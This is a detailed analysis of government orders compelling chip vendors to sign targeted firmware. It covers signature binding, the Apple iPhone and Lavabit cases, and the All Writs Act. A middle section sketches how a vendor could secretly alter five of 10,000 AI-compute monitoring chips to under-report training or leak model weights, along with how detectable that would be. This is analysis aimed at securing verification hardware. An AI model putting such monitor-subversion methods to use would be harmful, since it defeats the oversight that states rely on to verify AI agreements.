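# Government orders that compel chip vendors to sign targeted firmware updates

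## How a signed firmware update can be aimed at chosen devices

Compelled signing happens when a state orders a chip vendor, under threat of legal penalty, to cryptographically sign software for the vendor's own products. Many modern processors run only low-level software with a valid cryptographic signature. This keeps thieves and hackers from loading their own code. It also lets the vendor change what a chip does years after selling it, and a government with authority over the vendor may want to use that ability. In the best-known attempt, a US court ordered Apple in 2016 to produce special software for a single iPhone, and Apple fought the order. Laws in Britain, Australia and China raise the same issue in other forms. Compelled signing becomes a matter between states when one country depends on chips made by a company in a rival country.

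### Signatures and the boot chain

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. NVIDIA (2024), the largest designer of AI chips, describes it as "the software that allows hardware to run". Software that runs later depends on firmware, so if firmware reports a measurement incorrectly, every program that uses that measurement will have the wrong number.

A vendor marks firmware as its own using public-key cryptography, which relies on two linked numbers, a signing key that the vendor keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Perino (2016), in *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply*, explained the arithmetic to the court in the Apple case. Perino was technical director of an FBI unit that recovers data from electronic devices. The signer applies a private operation D to a message M to get the signature S = D(M). Anyone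 with the public key can apply the inverse operation E and check that E(S) = M. Nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from the public key, so a signature that passes the check must come from someone who holds the signing key. In practice, vendors sign a digest of the firmware, a short string that a hash function computes from the whole file. If anyone alters the file, the digest changes and the old signature no longer matches.

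An attacker might replace the code that performs this check, so vendors build the first code that runs into the silicon. On an iPhone, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor starts with code in read-only memory, which no later software can alter. That code contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on the next program, iBoot. Then iBoot checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Older iPhones, including the model in the 2016 case, have one more program between the read-only code and iBoot, and the same check applies to it. Engineers call this sequence a boot chain or chain of trust.

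Chips for data centres start in much the same way. In Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's open design for a security block inside larger chips, read-only code compares the vendor's public keys with a digest stored in fuses, and the chip does not start if they differ. NVIDIA's graphics processors verify firmware after each reset before loading it onto their internal controllers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, which covers models up to the Ampere generation. These checks establish who signed the code but do not test what it does.

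### One signature for one iPhone

An ordinary signature works on every device that holds the matching public key. Apple had gone further by 2016 and issued a separate signature for each phone at each update. Perino described the process in these steps:

1. The phone connects to a computer, which passes data about the phone to an Apple server. The data include "measurements" (digests of each part of the software to be installed), a random number for one-time use, known as a nonce, and the phone's Exclusive Chip Identification, or ECID. The ECID is a 64-bit number unique to the processor, and Apple does not treat it as a secret.
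2. The server assembles the software and signs the measurements, the nonce and the ECID together.
3. The phone checks the signature with its built-in public key. It then compares the ECID in the package with its own, and the nonce with the one it sent.
4. If all of them match, the phone installs the software. If any of them differs, it does not.

The server signs the measurements, the nonce and the phone's identifier (ECID) together. If someone copies the package to a second phone, the signature is still genuine, but the installation stops because the ECID in the package does not match that phone's. If they first change the ECID in the package to match the second phone, the signature check fails because the data no longer match the signature. Creating a valid signature for the new ECID would require the signing key, which only Apple holds. The nonce prevents anyone from saving an old package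 and installing it again later.

Perino described the 2016 system for one side in a lawsuit, working from Apple's published documents and FBI tests rather than Apple's source code. The outline still holds, since TU Graz's *iOS Platform Security* (2024), a university lecture, and Apple's own current account give the same steps. Apple's *Secure software updates* adds that the server compares the measurements it receives with a list of permitted versions and signs only if it finds a match. An image made for one customer would not be on that list. To comply with an order for such an image, someone at Apple would have to add it to the list or sign it another way. Apple also notes that every such update needs a connection to its servers, so the company receives the identifier of each phone that updates.

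The declaration also distinguishes the code from the signature. Code for guessing iPhone passcodes already existed. A flaw in the read-only memory of the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 had allowed forensic tools to load such code unsigned, until Apple corrected the flaw with the iPhone 4S in 2011. FBI staff later ran a published version, with minor changes, on an iPhone 6 Plus that could already run unsigned software, and it recovered the passcode. On an iPad Air 2, the program ran into Apple's time delays and would probably have erased the device. The existing code therefore needed more work before it could work on newer systems, and even then it could not have run on the locked phone without Apple's signature.

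Perino concluded from this that software signed for one phone would leave other iPhones as safe as before, and would keep the chain of trust intact even on the targeted phone. That seems technically right, at least while the vendor guards its key. Perino meant this to reassure, but it is worrying for the owner of the targeted phone, because the altered code passes every check and runs while the chip is working as designed.

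OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that whoever signs firmware for this open-source security chip can also restrict a signature to certain devices. The chip's read-only code reads from the hardware the parts of the device identifier that the signer selected, joins them to the firmware and computes one digest of the whole. If those parts differ from the values the signer used, the digest differs and the signature fails. In OpenTitan's *Manifest Format*, a draft specification, the identifier consists of eight 32-bit words, any of which the signer may select. One signature can therefore cover a single chip, or every chip that shares a chosen part of its identifier, such as a production batch if the manufacturer numbers its chips that way. NVIDIA has a related procedure for test firmware on its network devices. An operator generates a token from the device, a dedicated server signs the token,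 and the operator applies it. NVIDIA's instructions do not specify whether each token works on only one device.

### Ten thousand monitoring chips

A locked phone matters to its owner and the police, while verification hardware (chips or devices that report whether a state is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on AI training) matters to governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys how such hardware might work. Some of it would be security features inside the AI chips, and some would be separate equipment, such as taps on the network cables between chips or meters on their power supply. Between governments, the paper's "Prover" is the inspected state and its "Verifier" is the inspecting state, which relies on the result. Much of the technology does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security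 problems for features inside AI chips.

Owners might be unable to avoid this danger by refusing updates if chips followed the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The design puts a "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can see the data going in and out. To keep security fixes and rules current, the processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. Regular updates are useful because monitoring hardware with a known flaw is worth little, but each one gives whoever signs the firmware another chance to target chosen devices. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to audit, and would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to control its rules.

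Suppose 10,000 identical monitoring chips sit in the inspected state's data centres. Their vendor issues an update that installs the published image on 9,995 of them and a different image, with an equally valid signature, on the other five.

Who gains depends on which state the vendor answers to. If it is the inspected state, the five chips might report less computing than takes place. If it is the inspecting state, they might copy out the data centre's secrets, such as the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and this may need only one chip in the right place. Baker and colleagues are concerned with work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. The five monitors could hide a good deal of that work if each watched the traffic of a large cluster, but almost none if each watched a single AI chip.

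### Binding, delivery and triggers

A vendor could do this by binding the odd image to the five identifiers, as Apple does with its signatures, so that the other 9,995 chips cannot run it. Anyone who obtains a copy can study it but cannot use it on other chips. This makes binding the most precise method and the easiest to defend in court as harmless to other customers. If every device already gets its own signature, five more attract no attention.

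On hardware with no such feature, the vendor can target devices only by controlling who receives the update. Apple (2026) describes a setting on some older Macs that lets them accept a "global" signature, which never expires and works on any Mac with that setting. (iPhones and iPads do not accept global signatures.) A vendor with only global signatures would sign the altered image once and deliver it only to the targeted customer, through the customer's download account or a technician with a memory stick. The drawback for the government behind the order is that the image would run on all 10,000 chips, so other people could use it if it leaked.

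The vendor could also send every customer the same image, with code that misbehaves only on certain chips. Perino mentioned a version of this in a footnote, as an additional safeguard. The software could read the phone's ECID, compare it with a number written into the program, and exit if the two differed. A similar check could let the program work normally on most chips and change its behaviour on five. The trigger could also be a date or a particular kind of workload. All 10,000 customers' chips would then hold the offending code, so a single careful reader could find it if the vendor publishes the firmware in readable form and has not hidden the trigger well. Perino and Apple describe mechanisms, and neither reports that anyone has used selective delivery or a trigger against a customer.

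How visible the five chips are depends on the method. Some devices report on their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists, among the values that a network adapter returns, a 512-bit digest of its changeable firmware and a flag for debugging tokens. If the monitoring chips also reported a firmware digest, binding and delivery would each leave five digests that differ from the rest. The comparison is reliable only if a part of the chip that the update cannot change takes the measurement, because altered firmware that measures itself can return the expected digest. In OpenTitan, fixed code mixes the measurement of the next stage into the chip's keys, so changed firmware yields a different key. Whoever compares the digests must also know which ones are legitimate, and the vendor is usually the authority on that. The comparison cannot detect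 a trigger, because all 10,000 digests are the same.

Spot checks are unlikely to detect an update aimed at only five of 10,000 chips unless they cover a large share of the chips. If inspectors pick chips at random and never miss an altered image, checking a fraction f of the chips gives them a chance of about 1 − (1 − f)⁵ of finding at least one of the five. Checking 100 chips gives about a 5% chance. They would need to check roughly 1,300 for a 50% chance and about 4,500 for a 95% chance.

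### Five duties a law might impose

A state that wants those five images could impose several kinds of duty on the vendor. A duty to use an existing ability would make the vendor run its ordinary signing process on an image the state supplies. A duty to write something new would make the vendor's engineers alter the firmware themselves. A duty to surrender a key, or key disclosure, would let the state sign firmware for any of the 10,000 chips without asking again. Apple's guidance to developers, which Perino quoted, describes a signing identity as "completely compromised" once it leaves the physical control of those authorised to use it. A duty to report flaws would make the vendor disclose weaknesses, like the one in the iPhone 4, that might let the state load code the vendor never signed. A duty to keep silent, often imposed through a non-disclosure order, would forbid the vendor to tell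 its customers or the other government that five of the chips are different.

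## What Apple and Lavabit were ordered to do

A government can order a vendor to sign an update with a key the vendor keeps, or it can order the vendor to hand over the key and then sign whatever it likes without the vendor's help. American courts have issued orders close to both. In 2016, a federal court in California ordered Apple to make and sign software for one iPhone. In 2013, a federal court in Virginia ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to give the FBI its private encryption keys. Those keys protected messages in transit over the internet and did not sign software, so the case is only a partial guide to what might happen to a chip vendor's signing key.

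### The order for one iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police the same day. The FBI seized Farook's iPhone 5c under a search warrant. The phone belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to the search, but Farook had locked it with a passcode. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc* (2016), ten wrong guesses at the passcode would destroy the keys to the phone's data if Farook had left a setting called auto-erase on. The phone also imposed growing delays between guesses, up to an hour after the ninth failure.

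Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order on 16 February 2016, the day the government applied for it and before Apple had replied. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* has seven numbered paragraphs:

1. Apple must give "reasonable technical assistance" to the agents searching this phone, which the order identifies by model and serial number.
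2. The assistance must achieve three things. It must bypass or disable auto-erase, whether or not the setting is on. It must let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or another connection. Finally, software on the phone must not add any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself causes.
3. Apple may do this by providing a signed software file. The file would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave the operating system and stored data unchanged. Apple would code it with the phone's unique identifier so that it runs on no other phone. Either side could host the work. If Apple did, the FBI would test passcodes over a remote connection.
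4. Apple may use another technical method if the government agrees to it.
5. Apple must tell the government the reasonable cost of the service.
6. Apple must make reasonable efforts to keep the phone's data intact, but need not keep copies. Preserving evidence remains the agents' job.
7. If Apple believes that compliance would be unreasonably burdensome, it has five business days to ask the court for relief.

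The FBI would guess the passcode itself, and the order did not tell Apple to decrypt anything. The FBI claimed that guessing a four-digit code would take about 26 minutes, according to emptywheel's blog post *DOJ’s Clear Threat to Go After Apple’s Source Code* (2016). The phone ran only software that Apple had signed, so in practice Apple could hardly comply without signing something. The order did not strictly demand a signature, though, since its third paragraph lists a signed file only as something Apple's help "may include".

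The order therefore required Apple to write new code and sign it using its existing process. Apple would keep the signing key, and the government was willing to let it keep the phone and the finished file too while agents sent passcode guesses remotely. The order did not require secrecy, so Apple could fight it in public.

### Weeks for the first phone, minutes for the next

Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to develop the code, or 12 to 40 person-weeks of work. In its *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), filed on 10 March, the U.S. Department of Justice compared this with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000 and offered to reimburse the company's reasonable costs. It also pointed out that Apple would not have to give the government the code or explain how it worked.

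Apple answered five days later with several sworn statements, filed alongside the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016). In one, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's manager of user privacy, wrote that only a limited set of employees had the expertise for the work and that they would have to leave their normal security duties. The FBI had suggested that Apple start from existing passcode-guessing tools. Neuenschwander replied that this would save no time, because Apple would have to audit the unfamiliar code, adapt it and test the result before signing it.

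He also challenged Perino's claim that software for one phone would leave every other phone as safe as before. He explained that Apple writes one operating system for each model and adds a signature specific to each phone during installation. Once the FBI's version existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access could probably adapt it to another phone of the same model in "only minutes".

Both sides seem to be right about the technology. A thief could not use the finished file on a second phone, but Apple could sign it again for that phone very quickly. Apple would not sign again unless someone ordered it to, which protected the second phone, but the next order would take much less work to obey. If burden is measured only in hours of work, the second order would impose almost none.

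### How the case ended

Apple asked the court on 25 February to cancel the order, and the court set a hearing for 22 March, but it never took place. The government asked for a delay on 21 March because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The government reported success a week later, and Judge Pym vacated the order on 29 March without ruling on Apple's objections. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone contained information only about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

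The government had told the court that only Apple could provide the help it needed. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later worried that staff had hidden a way into the phone while she and the FBI's director told Congress that the bureau had none. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found no hidden capability and concluded that neither the testimony nor the court filings were inaccurate at the time.

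But it also found that the FBI had not looked everywhere. The unit that recovers evidence from devices, where Perino was technical director, had asked its partners only about tools they already had. A second FBI unit, which specialises in breaking into computers, contacted its outside suppliers only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the order. Its chief knew one supplier was almost 90 percent of the way to a working method and asked it to finish. The supplier came forward on 16 March and demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

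The FBI disputed part of this, saying the supplier had finished the work unprompted. The Inspector General noted that two other officials' testimony was consistent with the chief's account. One of them, the head of the evidence unit, admitted he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward. Hess called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign about encryption. The Inspector General found that the evidence unit should have checked with the suppliers before telling prosecutors that they had to compel Apple.

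The episode weakens the government's claim that it needed Apple's help, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. A judge who hears only the government's side, as Judge Pym did on 16 February, can do little to check whether there is another way in. The successful method also shows that a state that finds the right flaw may not need the vendor. An inspecting state therefore could not conclude that its monitoring chips were sound merely because no court had ordered the vendor to subvert them.

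### Lavabit's private keys

Lavabit, which had an estimated 400,000 or more users, offered paying subscribers two layers of encryption, one for stored mail and one for traffic between their computers and its servers. The second used SSL, then the standard method for protecting internet connections. SSL relies on pairs of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Lavabit had five pairs, one for each email protocol it supported, and all its customers shared them. Judge Agee explained for the federal appeals court in *In Re: Under Seal* (2014) that anyone with a private key could read the traffic it protected, sometimes including past traffic, and could impersonate Lavabit's server.

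The government began with a narrower order, obtained on 28 June 2013, to install a pen/trap device on one Lavabit account. The device records details such as senders, recipients and login times, but not the contents of messages. The court sealed the target's name, but emptywheel takes the target to be Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, told FBI agents that he would not defeat his own system, although he led them to believe that he could. A second order the same day required Lavabit to provide the data unencrypted.

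On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000. He would deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or from time to time as his schedule allowed, and wanted another $1,500 for daily updates. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check the accuracy of Levison's data. On 16 July it obtained a warrant for the keys. Levison then let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the FBI could not identify which of the encrypted traffic belonged to the target.

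On 1 August the trial judge ordered Lavabit to surrender the keys by five o'clock the next day. Levison handed over an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The government asked for a standard electronic format, got no reply, and on 5 August persuaded the judge to impose a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison provided the keys two days later and shut the company down. By then the government had lost six weeks of data.

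The trial judge accepted that the keys would in practice let the government read every customer's traffic, but he thought it reasonable to expect the government to collect only the target's data. Lavabit's customers therefore had to rely on the FBI's restraint, whereas Apple's other customers would have had the identifier check to protect them.

On 16 April 2014 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the finding that Lavabit and Levison were in contempt of court. Lavabit argued on appeal that the law on pen/trap devices did not authorise a demand for keys, but the court ruled on the narrow ground that Lavabit had never made that argument to the trial judge. Levison had objected there in one sentence, saying that turning over the keys would compromise all secure communications on his network, which Judge Agee called a "vague statement of personal preference".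 The legal site Just Security notes that the court left open whether the pen/trap law covers encryption keys, and Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* calls the ruling "less than it seems" for the same reason. A company that wants to resist such an order should make its full legal argument at the first hearing, but the case is weak support for the claim that the government may demand keys.

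It is weaker still for a chip vendor's signing key, which could let the FBI change what the customer's own hardware does. Lavabit's keys let the FBI read traffic or pose as Lavabit's server.

### Footnote 9

The government nevertheless cited the Lavabit case against Apple. In footnote 9 of its brief of 10 March 2016, it wrote that the FBI could not alter the phone's software without Apple's source code (the human-readable text of its programs) and its "private electronic signature". The government said it had not demanded them because it thought Apple would find such a request "less palatable", but that if Apple preferred to hand them over, this might require "less labor by Apple programmers". It then cited the Fourth Circuit's Lavabit decision as an example of a court punishing a company that failed to produce a key.

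The phrase "private electronic signature" is inexact. A signature belongs to one piece of data and is not secret, since the phone has to read it to check it. The footnote almost certainly means Apple's private signing key, which the FBI would have needed to sign its own software. Two pages later, the brief describes how Apple's electronic signature "allows software to be run on Apple hardware", and calls the signature and the source code "the keys to the kingdom".

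The FBI would have needed both the source code and the signing key to do the job itself, which is why the footnote mentions them together. The code would have helped its engineers write the altered software, and the key would have made the phone accept it.

emptywheel reads the footnote as a threat. Apple did too, and replied that the government "implicitly threatens" to seek the code and the key, with "catastrophic security implications". On its face the footnote is an offer, and the government did not follow it with a formal demand. But it put Apple in an awkward position. The more Apple complained about the work of writing code, the easier the government could make it sound to hand over a file. Measured in hours, key disclosure is the lighter burden. Measured by what the government could do afterwards, it is far heavier, because an order about one phone would have given the FBI the means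 to sign software for a great many others.

The government's brief was inconsistent about whether the alternative would work. As emptywheel points out, the government argued in another passage that it could not disable the phone's protections even with Apple's keys and source code, because it would know too little about Apple's software. The brief cites Neuenschwander for this, but he was explaining why Apple could not give the job to newly hired staff. The claim supported the argument that the FBI needed Apple's help, while the footnote suggested that Apple had an easier option. The footnote therefore looks more like pressure on Apple than a plan for opening the phone.

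### Reports of secret demands for source code

A week after the brief, the news site ZDNet reported that the US government had already sought source code from technology companies. The government wanted to find security flaws that could be useful in surveillance or investigations, according to Metzger's *ZDNet* (2016), a post to a cryptography mailing list that reproduces the story's opening. Some demands came in sealed civil cases and others through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret. ZDNet attributed this to one person with direct knowledge, whom it did not name because the information was probably classified.

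Other outlets repeated the claim, including Techdirt in *US Government Has Apparently Demanded, And Obtained, Tech Companies' Source Code* (2016), but they relied on ZDNet and so add little independent support. The best confirmation comes from a Justice Department spokesperson, who acknowledged past demands for both source code and private encryption keys, according to Schneier on Security's *Companies Handing Source Code Over to Governments*. The post says the wider report is believable but notes that nobody would discuss details on the record.

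Apple denied any part in this. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, swore in a statement filed with Hanna that the company had never given any government the source code of its phone software. This is good evidence that Apple had not done so up to March 2016, since a demand would have been hard to meet without him. However, Schneier on Security says that secrecy rules may keep even a chief executive from learning of such an order. There is little evidence about other companies. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the secret court's opinions, considered it unclear how far the government had sought orders from that court like the one against Apple.

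So American agencies have probably demanded source code at least occasionally, but how often and from whom is unknown. Such a demand gives an agency less power than compelled signing, because source code does not let anyone sign updates. It could still matter for monitoring chips, because a state that studied their firmware might find a flaw that let it load unsigned code, much as the FBI's supplier found its own way into Farook's phone.

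### Five monitoring chips under each order

Suppose a state orders the vendor of the 10,000 monitoring chips to treat five of them as the court ordered Apple to treat Farook's phone. The state would have to identify the five, and the vendor would build an altered image and sign it for those five only. To reach a sixth chip, the state would have to go back to the vendor, which could object again, although Neuenschwander's estimate suggests that the extra work would take minutes. If the vendor gave up its signing key instead, the state could sign whatever images it liked, as often as it liked, for the first five chips, all 10,000, or any other product that trusts the same key.

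The two orders also differ in how many people learn about each use. Apple's estimate implies that six to ten employees would have worked on the software for a single phone, and managers and lawyers would have known too. A state that supplied a finished image would need fewer people at the vendor, perhaps only those who run the signing system. Any of these people might object, resign or talk, even under a non-disclosure order. If the vendor handed over its key instead, a few employees would know it had done so, but they wouldn't know when the state used the key or against which chips.

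In that case, an inspecting state that found the five odd images could verify their signatures, but could not tell from the signatures alone whether the vendor or the government that issued the order had made them. A vendor that had signed nothing unusual could truthfully deny making the images, and its signing records would support the denial.

Recovery would also be harder for a chip vendor than it was for Lavabit. Levison made his keys useless for future surveillance by closing the service, and a company that stayed open could have switched to new ones. A chip vendor cannot do the same for hardware it has already sold, because the public key is fixed in the silicon and the chips will keep accepting updates signed with the matching private key, even if the vendor goes out of business. The only remedy is to design chips with spare keys and a way to retire the old one.

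Some vendors may be physically unable to hand over the signing key as a file. Many companies keep their keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally. The owner can set up the module so that the key never leaves it in readable form. Lavabit could print its keys on paper, so neither American case tested what a court would do about a key that nobody can extract.

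The protection is incomplete. A company whose whole product line depends on one key will normally keep a backup, often an encrypted copy that a second module can load once several employees present their access cards. A state could demand either that copy and the cards or the module itself, and then sign whatever it wanted without ever seeing the key. A vendor could make copying impossible by keeping no backup, but it would risk losing the key if the module failed. Even then, the state could order the vendor's staff to sign the altered image with the module.

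## Whether an American court can order a company to write and sign code

Judge Pym cancelled her order against Apple without deciding whether she had the power to make it. The two sides had argued that question at length, and a judge in Brooklyn had ruled in Apple's favour on it in a similar case. The two sides' arguments matter to any vendor that signs firmware, because the statute she relied on is more than two centuries old and mentions neither phones nor encryption.

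### The All Writs Act and the telephone company

The All Writs Act dates from 1789, when the first Congress set up the federal courts. A writ is a formal court order. The Act's current text lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions and agreeable to ...". *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016), the Brooklyn ruling, interprets this as three conditions. The order must help the court exercise a power it already has, it must be necessary or appropriate for that purpose, and it must fit established legal practice. A judge may still refuse an order that meets all three.

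Because of the first condition, the government cannot use the Act alone to start an investigation. In Apple's case, the court had already issued a search warrant for Farook's phone, and the order to Apple was supposed to help the FBI carry out that warrant.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI believed that an illegal gambling business in Manhattan was using two telephone lines and wanted to attach pen registers, which record the numbers that someone dials. A court ordered the telephone company to help. The company objected that a court could order this only alongside a wiretap order (Justia), but the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the order. The help was modest, since a telephone company only had to identify the right pair of wires and lease the officers a spare line, as Orrick (1980) explained in *United States of America v. Mountain States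 Telephone & Telegraph Company*.

Judges have taken three factors from that decision: how close the company is to the matter under investigation, how much the order would burden it, and how necessary its help is. Apple and the government accepted these factors but disagreed about how each one applied.

### Closeness

New York Telephone was close enough to the crime because a court had found probable cause to believe that criminals were using its lines "on a continuing basis". The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple was even closer. Farook's phone probably contained evidence, and Apple had kept control of the phone after selling it because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. The government called this control "suzerainty", the power of a feudal overlord. Apple's servers had also backed up some of the phone's data as late as October 2015. The government added that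 Apple had designed the barrier that was blocking the search.

Apple (2016) replied in its brief of 15 March that it did not own or hold the phone, and that the crime had ended months earlier. But the telephone company had owned the wires that the gamblers were using. Courts had also ordered a bank to provide card records and an apartment complex to provide camera footage, but in both cases investigators were still looking for a fugitive. Apple argued that no court had treated a software licence as a sufficient link, and that if a licence were enough, every manufacturer would stay linked to its customers forever.

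Apple's reading fits the earlier cases better. Much of the government's argument is about why Apple's help would be useful, which bears on necessity. But a company that signs its customers' software keeps some control over the product after selling it, unlike a company that makes safes, and a judge could reasonably give that some weight. The link would be stronger for a vendor of monitoring chips that stop working unless they get a newly signed update every three months.

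### Burden

If burden means hours of work, the government had the better case. Apple estimated that the work would take a small team a few weeks, and the government offered to pay. The government also argued that a court should ignore the burden of future orders. In 1977, the Supreme Court knew that New York Telephone would face more requests but considered only the one before it.

Apple argued that the court should consider more than the hours of work the order would require. The Supreme Court had observed that pen registers were "by no means offensive" to the telephone company, which used them itself to check bills and detect fraud. Apple had never built software to defeat its own protections, and said it would find doing so offensive. It also feared that the software might leak and put other people's phones at risk.

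There is some precedent for counting such risks. In *Plum Creek Lumber Co. v. Hutton* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California, refused to order a sawmill company to let its workers wear monitoring devices during a safety investigation. The devices could catch in the machinery, and the company would have paid for any accidents. The U.S. Department of Justice distinguished the case because nobody at Apple faced physical danger and because the safety inspectors had wanted the devices only to save time. Those distinctions are fair, but the case still weakens the government's claim that no precedent existed for considering future burdens. It gives Apple less support on the danger to other phone owners, since the sawmill's risks fell on the company and its workers.

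Apple also argued that if it built this software for the FBI, foreign states would demand it too. The government replied that such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. It cited Apple's own figures, in which China had asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and Apple had provided data 74% of the time. Apple answered that none of those requests had made it create software that weakened its users' security. This was a good answer, because a company can hand over existing records without making its products less secure.

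A chip vendor would probably also argue that foreign customers would stop buying its monitors if they learned of such an order. The loss could be severe, but courts have given this kind of harm little weight. New York Telephone and Mountain Bell, the company in Orrick's case, both raised concerns about customers' privacy or trust and lost.

### Necessity

In 1977 the Supreme Court saw "no conceivable way" for the FBI to carry out its surveillance without the telephone company. Apple treated this phrase as the standard and argued that the government had not met it. The FBI had not shown that other agencies, such as the National Security Agency, were unable to open the phone. The FBI had also arranged for the password to Farook's online storage account to be changed, which Apple said ended any chance of getting the phone to back itself up. The FBI's director told Congress that changing the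 password was a mistake.

The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the phone would not have backed itself up, because agents had found it switched off and it would have had to be unlocked first. The department also had a good legal argument. In the *New York Telephone* case, the FBI could have installed its own pen registers, but only where they might be noticed, and the Supreme Court did not ask whether the FBI had first consulted the whole federal government. The All Writs Act requires only that an order be "necessary or appropriate".

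The government had the better reading of the precedent, but Apple turned out to be right that its help was not needed, because an outside supplier opened the phone without it. With a monitoring chip, the government could easily show that it needed the vendor's help if the signature check had no known flaw. The vendor could seldom prove that a flaw was known, since that knowledge would probably be secret and held by the government.

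### Computers programmed to trace calls

Apple told the court that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company write software. The government responded by citing two appeals court decisions about tracing telephone calls. One came from the Ninth Circuit, so Judge Pym would have had to follow it if it applied.

That case began in 1978, when tax investigators in Phoenix suspected the owner of a sporting goods store of taking illegal bets. A court ordered Mountain Bell to trace incoming calls to three of his numbers for up to 20 days. According to Orrick, a technician programmed a computer in the telephone exchange to recognise calls to those numbers. The computers that routed calls from other exchanges needed programming too, for a total of twelve computers. When a call arrived, the system paused it, looked up the tracing program, recorded the caller's number if it could, then put the call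 through. This took about two and a half times as much machine time as a normal call. Mountain Bell complained about the strain on its staff and equipment, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the order.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, had reached the same result a few months earlier in *In the Matter of the Application of the United States of America* (Seitz, 1979), which concerned three tracing orders in gambling investigations. On the newest equipment, typing in the program took less than a minute. On older equipment, a skilled worker might have to follow the call by hand through several circuits, which took 10 to 15 minutes and seldom succeeded. None of the orders had required manual tracing in practice, and Seitz warned that a heavier burden might have changed the result.

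These cases show that a court can make a company program a computer, but they are much weaker support for making it write code that defeats its own product's security. Both sets of telephone companies could already trace calls and did so without a court order, for example to identify people who made obscene or annoying calls. The government pointed out that someone must have spent longer developing the tracing program. But the companies already had that program, whereas the order would have required Apple to create its software.

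The telephone companies also owned the switches whose settings they changed, while Apple would have changed how a customer's phone protected its contents. Orrick called the Mountain Bell holding "a narrow one" and tied it to the company's position as a heavily regulated public utility. Neither Apple nor a chip vendor is such a utility.

The cases come closer to compelled signing when the government supplies the code. Suppose the government wrote the altered firmware for the five monitoring chips and asked the vendor only to put it through the usual signing process. The vendor would be doing something it can already do, on its own equipment, perhaps for a few minutes. It could still argue that the firmware would damage a customer's chip, but it could no longer object to being made to write code.

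The Ninth Circuit did side with Mountain Bell on one procedural point, saying that a telephone company should normally get notice and a hearing before a court orders it to help with surveillance. Judge Pym instead signed her order first and gave Apple five business days to object. Orrick added that the judge could hold the hearing in private, so a prior hearing would help a chip vendor but not necessarily its customers.

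### The 1994 wiretap law

Apple also argued that Congress had already decided what companies must do. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires telephone carriers to build their systems so that they can isolate and intercept communications when a court orders it. The law also has limits, and Apple relied on three of them:

- CALEA does not authorise the police to dictate how communication services design their equipment, features or systems. The same limit covers manufacturers of telecommunications equipment.
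- Its duties do not apply to information services, which include electronic messaging.
- A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

Apple argued that if a telephone carrier need not create a way to decrypt messages, Congress cannot have wanted to put that burden on a company it had exempted. Apple quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI's director in 1994, who had told a joint hearing of House and Senate subcommittees that if a company gave him encrypted data, "that is my problem".

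The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the clause on design limits only what "this subchapter" authorises agencies to do, and does not take away a power that courts have under another statute. It also argued that Apple was acting as a software developer when it wrote the phone's operating system, and that CALEA's rules for manufacturers concern equipment for carriers rather than customers' phones.

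The government's reading fits the wording better, because a clause saying that one law "does not authorize" something does not stop other laws from authorizing it. The government was less convincing when it denied that the order dictated a specific design, since the order listed the protections the software had to remove. But Apple could use another method if the government agreed.

CALEA would probably help a chip vendor less than it helped Apple. Apple could at least point to its messaging and video-call services, but a company that sells monitoring chips may have nothing similar. A vendor of network equipment might claim protection as a manufacturer but would have to overcome the government's narrow definition of that term. Otherwise, the vendor would have to argue more broadly that Congress says so explicitly when it wants companies to build in access for the police.

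### The Brooklyn ruling

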